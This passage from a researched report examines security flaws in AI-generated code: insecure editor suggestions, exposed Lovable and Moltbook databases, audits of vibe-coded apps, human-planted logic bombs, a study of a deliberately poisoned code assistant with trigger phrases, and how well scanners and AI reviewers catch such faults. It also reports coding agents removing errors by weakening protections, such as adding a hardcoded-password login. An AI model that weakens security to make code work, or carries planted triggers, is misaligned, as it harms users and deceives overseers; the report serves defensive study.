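urllib3 normally prints a warning when a program makes an encrypted request without validating the certificate, and this line silences it. Larson rejected the suggestion and began to create a `PoolManager`, the object that makes the requests. The model then suggested this setting for it:

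```
cert_reqs='CERT_NONE'
```

That turns off certificate validation and hostname verification for every request made through the object. A programmer who accepted both suggestions would also have turned off the warning that validation was missing.

This mistake differs from the one GPT-5.5 made in Java, where the model left out lines that the basic TLS socket needs. urllib3 validates certificates by default, so the program would have been safe if the suggested setting hadn't overridden that default. The model probably learned the two lines from the many scripts and forum answers that use them to get rid of certificate errors, although Larson didn't investigate the cause. Schuster and colleagues produced similar suggestions by poisoning a model, but nothing in this case points to poisoning.

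Larson reported the behaviour to JetBrains, which makes PyCharm. By Larson's account, support staff confirmed that it was not a "direct security vulnerability", but asked Larson not to publicize it and pointed to the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. Larson waited 90 days and heard nothing substantive from the developers. A newer version of the plugin made the same two suggestions, and Larson published the report on 10 June 2026.

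Part of the dispute is whether such a suggestion should get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue in which each entry normally identifies a flaw in a particular product. It is hard to say which product is flawed here. urllib3 behaves as the programmer configures it, and PyCharm's own connections are unaffected. The vulnerable product is the program being written, and only if the programmer accepts the suggested line. Updating PyCharm wouldn't repair a program that already contains that line.

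The case for assigning a CVE number is mostly practical, since companies are less likely to prioritize a bug report that has no security angle. Larson agrees with JetBrains that an insecure suggestion isn't a direct vulnerability and thinks CVE numbers are neither appropriate nor helpful here, but still wants vendors to fix the suggestions at the source. That seems right, because few settings switch off certificate checks in popular libraries, and an editor could refuse to suggest them before anyone agrees on whether the fault is a vulnerability.

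Larson tested one library in one editor. The test shows that a widely used product makes this suggestion, but not how many programmers see or accept it. Larson has "no doubt" that every code generation model has similar examples, but did not test this.

### Lovable and the missing row policies

Lovable builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. In this practice, known as vibe coding, a model writes nearly all of the code and often nobody reads it. Many Lovable applications store their data in PostgreSQL databases hosted by Supabase, and the visitor's browser queries the database directly. Because there is no server program in between, only the database's row-level security rules limit which rows a visitor can read.

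On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer was looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. Changing one of the page's own requests returned the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, then describes a wider scan:

1. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, took the list of 1,645 projects on Lovable's showcase site. They got it from an address on the showcase site that itself lacked row-level security.
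2. A script opened each project's homepage and recorded the requests it sent to outside services.
3. The script changed each request to ask for all the data and noted whether it got an answer.

A scan retrieved data from 303 addresses belonging to 170 projects, or 10.3% of those scanned. The data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other paid services.

The 10.3% could be too high or too low. The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it would have missed tables that only appear further inside a site. But some tables are meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't explain how the script told them apart. Some examples in the statement are functions that return access tokens, such as one for Google Maps, and row policies wouldn't necessarily protect those functions. The showcase also wasn't a random sample of Lovable's projects.

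Personal data was exposed, however. On 14 April 2025, a Palantir engineer independently posted a similar finding that included home addresses and personal debt amounts. Palmer's disclosure cites this post as evidence of active exploitation, although the engineer was demonstrating the exposure publicly, not stealing data.

A detail in the technical advisory *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) may explain why generated applications are prone to this fault. Supabase turns on row-level security automatically for tables created in its visual editor, but not for tables created with SQL commands. A beginner who uses the editor therefore gets the protection without knowing about it, while a coding tool that creates tables by writing SQL has to include an extra line to turn it on.

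Lovable added a security scan on 24 April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a policy, so a policy that lets everyone read everything would pass. In late May, Palmer went back to Linkable, by then a paid site maintained by a Lovable employee. The database now filtered requests from logged-in users, but a request with the login information removed could read and write everything. Without paying, Palmer added a record marked as paid.

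### Who is responsible for the exposed data

Lovable disputes the CVE entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, 2025). A copy of the entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and shows that the dispute was still open when the entry last changed, on 15 April 2026 (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025).

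There is something to the company's argument. Only the owner of an application knows which rows should be public, and no platform can work out the right policy for every customer. Palmer replies that the platform should be secure by default, because many of its users don't know what row-level security is. (Palmer worked at Replit, which also sells an AI application builder, and so had a competitor's interest in the matter.)

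Palmer has the stronger argument about the default. A platform can turn on row-level security for every new table without knowing how the application works. The site would look empty until someone wrote a policy. The customer would still have to work with the tool to write one that fits the application, but with this default, a mistake would be more likely to break the site than to expose the data.

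A later incident casts doubt on whether customers can take on this responsibility alone. For eleven weeks in early 2026, any Lovable user with the link to a public project could read its source code and the owner's conversation with the model. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) accepts the blame and calls the company's first reply "dismissive". Researchers had reported the problem since February, but the contractor that sorted the reports closed them because Lovable's instructions still described the access as intended. The fault was in Lovable's own service, so it isn't evidence about the code it generates for customers. But Lovable also writes that many users thought "public" meant only that visitors could see the finished site. Users who misread that setting are unlikely to spot a faulty row policy.

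### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment and people mostly watch. It became popular within days in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* names Matt Schlicht as its founder. Schlicht said publicly that AI had written all of the code.

The cloud security company Wiz examined Moltbook on 31 January. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, its researchers found a Supabase key in the site's JavaScript within minutes. Anyone could use the key to read and change the whole database of about 4.75 million records. These included 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. An attacker with an agent's token could post as that agent. Some of the conversations also exposed keys for OpenAI accounts.

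The key's presence in the page was not itself the mistake, because Supabase intends this kind of key to be public. The browser needs it to identify the project, and the database then treats the visitor as an anonymous user and applies the row policies for such users. The key is harmless if those policies restrict access, but Moltbook had none, so the key gave access to everything in the database. At Linkable, Palmer had also first thought the public key was the problem, before realizing it was the missing policies.

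The repair took about three hours from the first report:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed data |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook closes messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks writing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
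| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

The first fix only stopped people from reading the sensitive tables, so anyone could still change posts. Wiz confirmed this by editing a live post. Because posts are public, it was easy to overlook that their table also accepted changes from anyone. PostgreSQL lets an administrator set separate rules for reading and changing rows, and a public table needs rules for changes as much as a private one does. Open write access was particularly dangerous on this site because thousands of agents read the posts, and some might have followed instructions that an attacker planted there.

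Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting. Schlicht's statement is good evidence that a model wrote the application, but it doesn't establish which model, what Schlicht asked for, or whether the model's output mentioned row-level security. Wiz's account also doesn't show that criminals took any data. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same fault, which at least shows that it was easy to find.

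### Audits of AI-built applications

People report cases like Moltbook because something went badly wrong, so a collection of them can't show how common the fault is. Measuring that requires choosing applications without knowing beforehand whether they are faulty. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) came close to this in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. Of these, 984 were web applications running on the public internet, and the team audited a random sample of 200 of them.

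Two AI coding agents each audited every application twice, with different security instructions. The team then narrowed the results down:

```
reports from the four audits                     11,150
distinct flaws that AI had introduced             2,125
left after an AI agent checked for exploits       1,287
left after two people reviewed each one           1,186
```

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of the 1,186 flaws, and the reviewers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical. Broken access control, the category that covers the Lovable and Moltbook faults, was the most common, with 339 flaws in 64% of applications. Cryptographic failures affected 36.5% of applications. That category covers more than TLS. For example, one application "encrypted" login tokens with a reversible encoding and kept them in the browser.

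Deng and colleagues also used the code, its comments and its history to try to work out how each flaw was introduced. This is evidence about why models leave out security checks, which the laboratory tests of TLS code did not settle. The researchers attribute 174 flaws (15%) to designs meant for a quick demonstration and another 100 (8%) to fixes that removed an error by weakening a protection. In one application, an agent got around a Supabase login error by adding a second login method with a password written into the code. A further 50 flaws were temporary shortcuts that nobody went back to fix. One login page had a note to add password verification later, and until then it let in anyone who entered a registered email address.

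The wish to get something working therefore seems to cause some of the insecure code outside the laboratory, but not most of it. Deng and colleagues classify the largest group, 63%, as knowledge defects, where the agent or the user failed to recognize what security the application needed. These labels involve a lot of judgment, because a comment such as "for demo" doesn't always show why a model wrote the line.

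The 91% is a rate only for open-source projects whose history shows that AI wrote nearly everything, and it doesn't measure whether people would have done better. For context, Deng and colleagues cite a figure of 3.74% for broken access control from OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks web security risks, but they warn against comparing it with their 64% because the data and methods are so different. Their audits used 2.85 billion tokens, or about 14 million per application. An equally thorough search might well find flaws in most small websites that people wrote.

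*SWE-chat* (2026) does include a human comparison. It is a study of how people use coding agents in their own projects, and it ran the scanner Semgrep on the code before and after each commit. The new findings per 1,000 lines were:

| Who wrote the commit | New findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| AI, by vibe coding | 0.47 |
| A person and AI together | 0.15 |
| A person alone | 0.12 |

The vibe-coded commits did almost four times as badly as the human ones in the Semgrep scan, a difference that is hard to dismiss. But people chose which tasks to hand over. If they gave the agent new web pages and databases and kept documentation and small corrections for themselves, the agent's code would contain more findings even if it was equally well written. Semgrep findings are also not confirmed vulnerabilities. The low figure for joint work suggests that the lack of human involvement matters more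 than the use of a model, though the choice of tasks could explain that too.

Few of these scans report TLS faults separately, but *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) does. It reports 853 Semgrep findings in 675 security-related changes that AI agents proposed to real projects. Certificate validation errors were among the top weaknesses in the open proposals from Cursor, an AI code editor. Nobody had yet accepted or rejected these proposals, so the errors had not reached users.

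### Counting vulnerabilities in AI-written code

The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech keeps a running count of published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 of them between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, including 43 that are high or critical. The project's Vibe Security Radar methodology page explains how it attributes a flaw:

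1. It takes a published advisory and finds the commit that fixed the flaw.
2. It uses git blame, a tool that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from.
3. It looks in that commit for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
4. A language model examines the flaw and judges whether that commit really caused it.

One of the listed flaws, in a chat plugin for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, resembles a firewall mistake. The plugin could restrict access to an approved list of users, but if the list was empty, it let in everyone who could send it messages. None of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard concerns certificate validation.

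The method probably misses many cases, because only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had a fix it could trace, and many tools leave no signature. Claude Code tops the list, but Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that this is mostly because it always leaves a signature, while inline suggestions from GitHub's Copilot leave no trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, also found almost no trace of Copilot in commit histories, and recommends a standard label for AI-written commits.

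Git blame creates another gap, particularly for TLS. It can trace a line that a fix changed or deleted, but the fix for a missing hostname check may only add lines, leaving no faulty line to trace.

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The estimate draws on projects like OpenClaw, which relied heavily on vibe coding and had more than 300 advisories. The lab could confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers had removed most traces of AI use. This is reasonable evidence that the count is too low, but it gives little basis for estimating by how much.

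Zhao says in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count of 78 is a lower bound, since AI may have been involved in other advisories where the lab couldn't detect it. Dividing 78 by the total of 46,831 therefore doesn't show that AI causes 0.2% of vulnerabilities.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March. People may be publishing more AI-written code, or they may be searching harder for vulnerabilities, since AI tools also help find them. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes most of the general rise in advisories to such tools. Nobody can tell whether AI-written code got better or worse without knowing how much of it people published each month.

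The two best-known exposures don't fit this kind of count. One CVE number covers at least 170 Lovable applications, and Palmer lists no patch for it, so there is no fix to trace. Wiz's account of Moltbook gives no CVE number. Help Net Security notes that quickly built, throwaway applications often have flaws that never reach any registry, and nobody is likely to have read the code of such applications.

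### Logic bombs that people planted

All of the AI-linked cases so far look accidental, and none had a trigger. People wrote the confirmed logic bombs in real software described below.

In November 2025, the security company Socket reported nine sabotaged packages on NuGet, the main library of reusable code for Microsoft's .NET platform. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) traces them to a single account that published them in 2023 and 2024. Together they had 9,488 downloads. Most help programs use SQL Server, PostgreSQL or SQLite databases, and they work as advertised. About 20 harmful lines sit among thousands of useful ones.

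In the database packages, those lines run each time the program sends a query. The trigger is a date: 8 August 2027 in one SQL Server package, and 29 November 2028 in the PostgreSQL, SQLite and other SQL Server versions. After that date, the code draws a random number at every query and, about one time in five, shuts down the whole program. The chance that the program is still running after *n* queries is

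*P(still running) = 0.8ⁿ*

which is 33% after five queries and about 1% after twenty. An online shop that makes 100 queries a minute would last about three seconds on average.

Pandya argues that the randomness would make the sabotage look like ordinary crashes. That may be true of a single crash, but a program that fails within seconds of every restart, starting on the same day for every customer, would look suspicious. The long delay probably protects the culprit better. By 2027, the developers who installed the package may have changed jobs, and few people would connect the crashes with something installed three years earlier.

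A ninth package, Sharp7Extend, targets programs that control Siemens industrial equipment. It shuts these programs down at random from the moment of installation until June 2028. A delayed payload also makes about 80% of a program's commands to the equipment fail without an error message. These failures begin 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts, so a short test would not reveal them.

Socket found the packages by examining published code, 21 months before the first of the future dates. Its AI scanner flagged Sharp7Extend for malicious code and for imitating the name of a legitimate library, Sharp7. Socket sells this kind of scanning, so it has an interest in publicizing such finds, but its report includes the code containing the dates. The packages were still available when Socket published, but BeyondMachines' *Malicious NuGet packages carry time-delayed logic bombs* reports that they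 are no longer in the registry. Pandya reports no sign that a model wrote any of them.

The other case came to light only when the logic bomb went off. Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio company, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev plants kill switch in ex-employer's network* identifies as the power management company Eaton. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* reports that he began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities. Some of his code crashed servers by endlessly creating new threads (tasks that run in parallel), and some deleted colleagues' profiles.

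The logic bomb checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company directory and would lock out every user if it wasn't. It locked them out on 9 September 2019, affecting thousands of people around the world and costing the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. One US Department of Justice release says Lu had been put on leave that day. Another, *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, says the company had dismissed him. Leave is more consistent with the first release's statement that he worked there until October.

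Neither release explains how investigators traced the code to Lu, but he had put his initials in the function's name. `IsDLEnabledinAD` is short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing user accounts. Lu's search history showed that he had looked up how to hide processes and delete files quickly. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

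Comparable evidence would be hard to get for a logic bomb in model-written code. An AI signature on the commit would show which tool produced the lines, but a person can ask an ordinary model for a date check and then blame the model. To attribute the bomb to the model, investigators would need the original request and the exact model version. They would then have to show that the model adds such a check when nobody asks for one.

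## How well people, scanners and AI reviewers find these flaws

Socket found the sabotaged NuGet packages 21 months before their first future trigger date, but nobody at Davis Lu's company noticed his logic bomb until it locked everyone out. The studies below tested how well people, scanners that apply fixed rules, and language models find insecure code and configuration. The flaws were mostly accidental, and none of the studies tested reviewers on a logic bomb.

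### People writing with an assistant

A model's mistakes would matter less if the people using it reliably noticed them. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks with a security risk in each. Of these people, 33 could ask an assistant built on Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. This is how many answers were fully secure:

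| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

Participants who used the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. Perry and colleagues call these participants' code significantly less secure, but the statistical evidence is mixed. Simple comparisons found significant differences for particular mistakes, such as database queries open to injection (36% with the assistant, 7% without). A regression that also accounted for security training and experience gave a p-value of 0.056 for all tasks together, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the five tasks reached significance on its own once the researchers corrected for running several tests.

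On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure than people without it did. Among the assistant's users, those who wrote insecure code also trusted it more than those who wrote secure code. On the directory task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among users with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers, though only about four users were in the secure group. One participant received a signing program that worked but was insecure. The participant fixed a missing import, wrote tests that checked only whether the program could sign messages, and submitted it when they passed.

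Codex is long out of date, and the main result may be too. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers to write the login and link-management functions of a website. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. Their working programs averaged 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of five possible security points, respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, but they point in the opposite direction from the 2022 results. Insecure password storage appeared in 40% of programs written without AI and 19% of those written with it. In every group, about 95% of programs let another website send requests in a logged-in user's name.

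More experienced programmers wrote somewhat safer code in this study, but security experience made no significant difference. Some participants said they used their experience to check Gemini's answers. One participant with less knowledge trusted the code because they couldn't tell whether it was insecure.

Only one of these experiments included a TLS task. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers wrote two pieces of Java code, one with GitHub's Copilot and one without AI. One piece had to open a TLS socket, the task on which GPT-5.5 usually left out the hostname check, and the other had to get permission to read a user's Gmail inbox. Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o, helped the developers write working code but did not significantly improve how securely they used the libraries.

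All 44 participants knew that Mousavi and colleagues would grade their code for security, but only two explicitly considered security in their requests to Copilot, and many did not recognize that their finished code was insecure. The researchers later tried requests that targeted security, which prevented some of the mistakes but not all. They had recruited participants through a freelancing site and allowed two hours for both tasks, so a developer with more time and a stake in the product might be more careful.

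A separate reviewer might also be more careful, because they aren't trying to finish a program as the participants in these experiments were. But a reviewer who doesn't know that Java's basic TLS socket doesn't check the hostname against the certificate won't notice that the code for this check is missing, however much time they have.

### Developers given a poisoned assistant

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether professionals would notice planted flaws. They poisoned an open code model and built it into an extension for a popular code editor. Ten developers used it to complete lines as they typed, ten used it to generate whole snippets from a description, and ten worked without it. The triggers were ordinary phrases such as "sql query", so participants could set them off just by asking for help. The researchers didn't tell them the model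 was poisoned.

The participants had to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address. The table shows how many made each insecure choice, whether or not it came from the tool:

| Insecure choice | No tool | Line completion | Whole snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
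| Database query open to injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command open to injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

All but one of the 34 insecure choices in the last column came from the poisoned suggestions. People who generated snippets tended to skim the code, check that it ran and submit it. Those who used line completion usually began by copying an example from the web, which often bypassed the poisoned model. One of them had already chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of a weak one while fixing an unrelated error.

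The tool can't be blamed for every flaw, because nine of the ten developers without it made the same mistake in the database task. In the system command task, eight developers without the tool wrote safe code because Python's command function is safe by default and they never turned on the option that makes it dangerous. The poisoned model suggested turning that option on, much as PyCharm's model suggested turning off certificate validation.

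Security experts did no better overall. All eight who had the tool used a fixed encryption key. Several said afterwards that they knew about such problems but had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. The comparison is rough because each group had only four experts, and Oh and colleagues note that some of the experts didn't know much about encryption.

The insecure setting was in plain view each time, but recognizing it took specialist knowledge. A logic bomb may be easier for people to recognize, because any programmer can understand a line that shuts down the program after a certain date. The difficulty is getting someone to read that line. A person who only checks that the program runs would not have seen the few harmful lines in the NuGet packages.

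### How a scanner finds a disabled certificate check

Scanners do read every line, and some TLS faults suit them very well. GitHub's rule for Rust looks for the two "danger" switches described earlier. A simple text search for the switch followed by `(true)` would catch the usual form but miss this one:

```
let accept_any = true;
let client = reqwest::Client::builder()
    .danger_accept_invalid_certs(accept_any)
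    .build()
    .unwrap();
```

GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, can handle such cases because it analyses how values move through a program:

1. It turns the source code into a database of functions, calls and values.
2. The rule finds the calls to either switch.
3. It works backwards to see whether a value that turns the switch on can reach the call.
4. If so, it reports the call and the path that the value took.

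GitHub gives the rule a security severity of 7.5 and rates its precision as high, meaning it expects few false alarms. That is plausible, because the switch does only one thing and its name includes the word "danger". The main exception is test code, where a developer may have a good reason to accept a homemade certificate. The scanner can detect the switch without information about what the program is for, whether a person or a model wrote the line, or whether they meant any harm.

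A fixed rule works best when the fault is something the programmer added. Rust's libraries check both the certificate and the hostname by default, so an insecure program has to contain a switch that turns one of those checks off. With Java's basic TLS socket, the code is insecure because a line is missing, so a rule has to recognize the socket and then establish that nothing later turns on the hostname check. PostgreSQL's `sslmode=require` may not be in the source code, since many programs read their connection string from the environment when they start.

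General scanners also lack rules for many mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues ran 38 CodeQL security rules on 56 model-written Rust programs that encrypt data and got two warnings, both false. Their own checker, written for this kind of code, found faults in 57% of the programs, with no false alarms. They had tuned it after early tests, so it might do less well on unfamiliar code. These programs did not use TLS, but a clean CodeQL report evidently means little when CodeQL has no rule for the fault.

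### Certificate checks that scanners miss

Programmers can write the same mistake in many ways. In *From base cases to backdoors*, Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025) examined how Android apps choose a cipher and validate a server's certificate. They extracted 140,431 pieces of code from 20,508 apps, mostly companion apps for smart devices, and studied 5,704 of those pieces by hand.

Of the 21,682 functions that should validate a certificate, 34% were empty, so they accepted every certificate. Scanners look for empty functions because they are common and easy to recognize. Other functions contained code but gave little or no protection. More than 1,600 checked the certificate's expiry date, and about 62% of those checked nothing else, so an attacker could use any homemade certificate that had not expired. At least 63 only logged the certificate.

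The researchers then took the 23 most basic ways of writing such code and made a small faulty app for each. They ran six scanners on these, including CodeQL and CryptoGuard, the tool from the Java experiments:

| Result | Forms | Share of the real code written in these forms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scanner recognized the fault | 5 | 66% |
| Scanners recognized it only in part | 6 | 12% |
| No scanner could analyse it | 12 | 22% |

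The scanners did badly when judged by the number of forms they caught. They did much better on the forms that programmers use most, which is the argument for using fixed rules. But no form was caught by all six scanners, so a team that runs only one will get worse results than the first row suggests.

Some of the unusual code looked deliberate. In certain apps, the code displayed the name of a secure cipher setting but used a weak one when it ran. Olaiya and Nadkarni reported 161 apps to Google as possible backdoors, but they also suggest more ordinary motives, such as a contractor trying to get past a company's quality check. In either case, someone wrote the code so that a reviewer would miss it, and simple rules and quick readings are not good defences against that.

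None of the code in the study is known to be AI-written. Model-written code may be easier to scan because models tend to reproduce common patterns. The empty hostname checks that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, for example, were an obvious kind of flaw. Code that a model writes to an attacker's specifications might be no easier to scan than other code.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't need a separate rule for every way of writing a mistake. Firouzi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review the 430 GitHub scripts they had based their test of generated configuration on. People had found 341 security smells in those scripts.

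GPT-4o found 42% of the smells and Gemini found 51% with a plain prompt to analyse the code as a security expert. Their rates rose to about 90% and about 67% with a guided prompt to identify the configuration tool, list possible smells, check the code and comments against the list, and report each problem with its line number.

Context also mattered. With the plain prompt, both models found at least 71% of the smells in short snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Reviewers normally get whole scripts, which contain more variables and settings, and this may make a smell harder to notice.

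The overall improvement hides a serious failure. One of the smells was the use of HTTP without TLS. The models found this share of cases:

| Model and prompt | Ansible (27 cases) | Puppet (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, guided | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini, plain | 59% | 82% |
| Gemini, guided | 0% | 65% |

Gemini was much worse at finding unencrypted connections in the Ansible scripts with the guided prompt, and missed all of them. The paper doesn't explain why, and the same prompt slightly improved Gemini's result on Ansible snippets from Stack Overflow.

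GPT-4o's overall gain is also less relevant to network security than it looks. About nine tenths of the extra smells it found were passwords in the script or suspicious comments, such as a note about unfinished work. The guided prompt specifically told the model to check comments. GPT-4o found 41 of the 44 cases of HTTP without TLS, up from 36.

Both models are old, and current ones may do much better. Even so, before relying on an AI reviewer, a team should probably test the exact model and prompt on scripts with known faults and check the results for each kind of fault.

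In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested Copilot's review feature on open-source code with known vulnerabilities. It often missed serious ones, including database injection, and commented mostly on style and spelling. AI reviewers can also overlook a small but important bug in code that looks familiar, as *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2026) reports, and an attacker can exploit this tendency.

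### Planning and review by coding agents

A coding agent can review its own work before a person sees it. *Capability Without Security*, published in July 2026 by the independent researcher Ilya Kabanov, tested how much this helps. Express Computer reports that four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) attempted 200 tasks in real open-source projects. Each task was built around a vulnerability the project had once had.

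Between 83% and 95% of the solutions worked, depending on the model, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the vulnerability. The previous generation had solved 44% to 61% of the tasks, so the models had become much better at programming while the secure share stayed flat. Kabanov then tried several remedies:

| Change to the process | Effect |
|---|---|
| A reminder to follow good security practice | 1 to 8 points more secure solutions |
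| More reasoning effort | No security gain, and half as many working solutions |
| Listing possible threats before writing code | 43% to 49% worked and were secure |
| Listing threats, then a separate security review | 47% to 56% worked and were secure |

Planning seems to have helped more than reviewing. Adding the review raised the range by only four to seven points, and the two steps together used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. About half of the security issues flagged in the study were false alarms.

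Sometimes a model named the right defence in its plan and then wrote vulnerable code anyway. In the Java experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.5 avoided the mistakes that the prompt described, but those programs were short. In a large project, the model has to work out which threats matter and apply the defence in the right place.

According to *Capability Without Security*, Checkmarx initiated and funded the study, while Kabanov's organization kept control of the design and conclusions. Checkmarx sells security testing, so a finding that AI-written code needs more checking suits its business. The company describes the 24% to 36% as a share of working solutions rather than of all solutions, but the difference is small because most solutions worked.

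Every task contained a known trap, so these figures do not give a rate for everyday programming. They also combine many kinds of vulnerability. A team that mostly worries about TLS could probably do better with the short list of known mistakes than with a general instruction to think about threats.

### Why most logic bomb alerts would be false

Suppose a company checks 100,000 changes to its software, and exactly one of them contains a logic bomb. Its AI reviewer is very good. It flags 90% of logic bombs and only 1% of harmless changes. All these numbers are invented, but they show what happens when the thing a reviewer is looking for is rare:

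```
expected real alerts       1 × 90%             0.9
expected false alerts      99,999 × 1%     1,000
real share of alerts       0.9 ÷ 1,000.9   about 1 in 1,100
```

If a person needs 20 minutes to investigate each alert, the company needs about 330 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to investigate them all, with a 90% chance that the bomb is among them. The person may well lose concentration long before reaching it.

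The general formula is

*P(bomb given an alert) = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))*

where *p* is the share of changes that contain a bomb, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The same formula applies to accidental faults, which are much more common. GPT-5.5 got 60% of its valid TLS programs wrong in the Java experiment. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the results would be:

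| How common the fault is | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

A reviewer that is equally accurate on both flaws can therefore be excellent at finding TLS mistakes and nearly useless at finding logic bombs. For the same reason, a tester can't expect the share of correct alerts in a study to hold in daily work. Almost 80% of the scripts that Firouzi and colleagues used had a smell, so there were few clean scripts that could trigger false alarms.

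One remedy is to review only sensitive changes. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 changes affect things like logins, scheduled jobs, data deletion or network access, and there is an 80% chance that the bomb is among them:

| | Review all 100,000 | Review 2,000 sensitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the bomb | 90% | 72% |
| Expected false alerts | 1,000 | 20 |
| Real share of alerts | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 29 |
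| Time to investigate | About 330 hours | About 7 hours |

The company accepts a detection rate 18 percentage points lower and saves almost all of the work. An experienced person could use the time saved to read many of the sensitive changes in full, whether or not the model flagged them.

This depends heavily on the 80% chance that the sensitive group contains the bomb. If the bomb were equally likely to be in any change, that chance would be only 2%, and still only one alert in 1,100 would be real. An attacker who knows which changes get extra attention can also put the bomb somewhere else. The NuGet code ran during ordinary database queries, so a list limited to logins and deletions could have missed it. A sensible list would also include new outside packages and any code that stops a program when a date or an account status changes.

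Another remedy is to count an alert only when two reviewers both raise it. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, false alerts fall from 1,000 to 10. About one alert in 13 is then real, but the chance of flagging the bomb falls to 81%. Two language models may well be confused by the same harmless code or fooled by the same trick, in which case the second adds little. A person who asks the author why the date check is there is a more independent reviewer.

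It still makes sense to scan every change for disabled certificate checks, not just the sensitive ones, because such a rule takes little compute and should raise few false alarms. The calculation is mainly about where to direct human attention, which is scarcer.

### Matching the reviewer to the flaw

| Flaw | Suitable reviewer | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch that turns off certificate checks | Scanner, on every change | Scanners caught the commonest forms of related mistakes in Android apps | They do as well on model-written code |
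| A certificate check that rejects too little | Person who knows TLS | Scanners missed many unusual forms | Such a person would notice the fault |
| HTTP without TLS in server configuration | AI reviewer with a tested prompt | With the guided prompt, GPT-4o found 41 of 44 cases and Gemini found 11 | Newer models are more reliable |
| A firewall rule or row policy that admits too many people | Scanner for the obvious cases, then a person who knows who needs access | No direct comparison of reviewers | A scanner can't tell who should have access |
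| A logic bomb | AI reviewer or scanner to narrow the search, then a person | Only individual cases, such as Socket's discovery | Concentrating on sensitive changes makes the alerts manageable |

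## What running tests and formal checks can show

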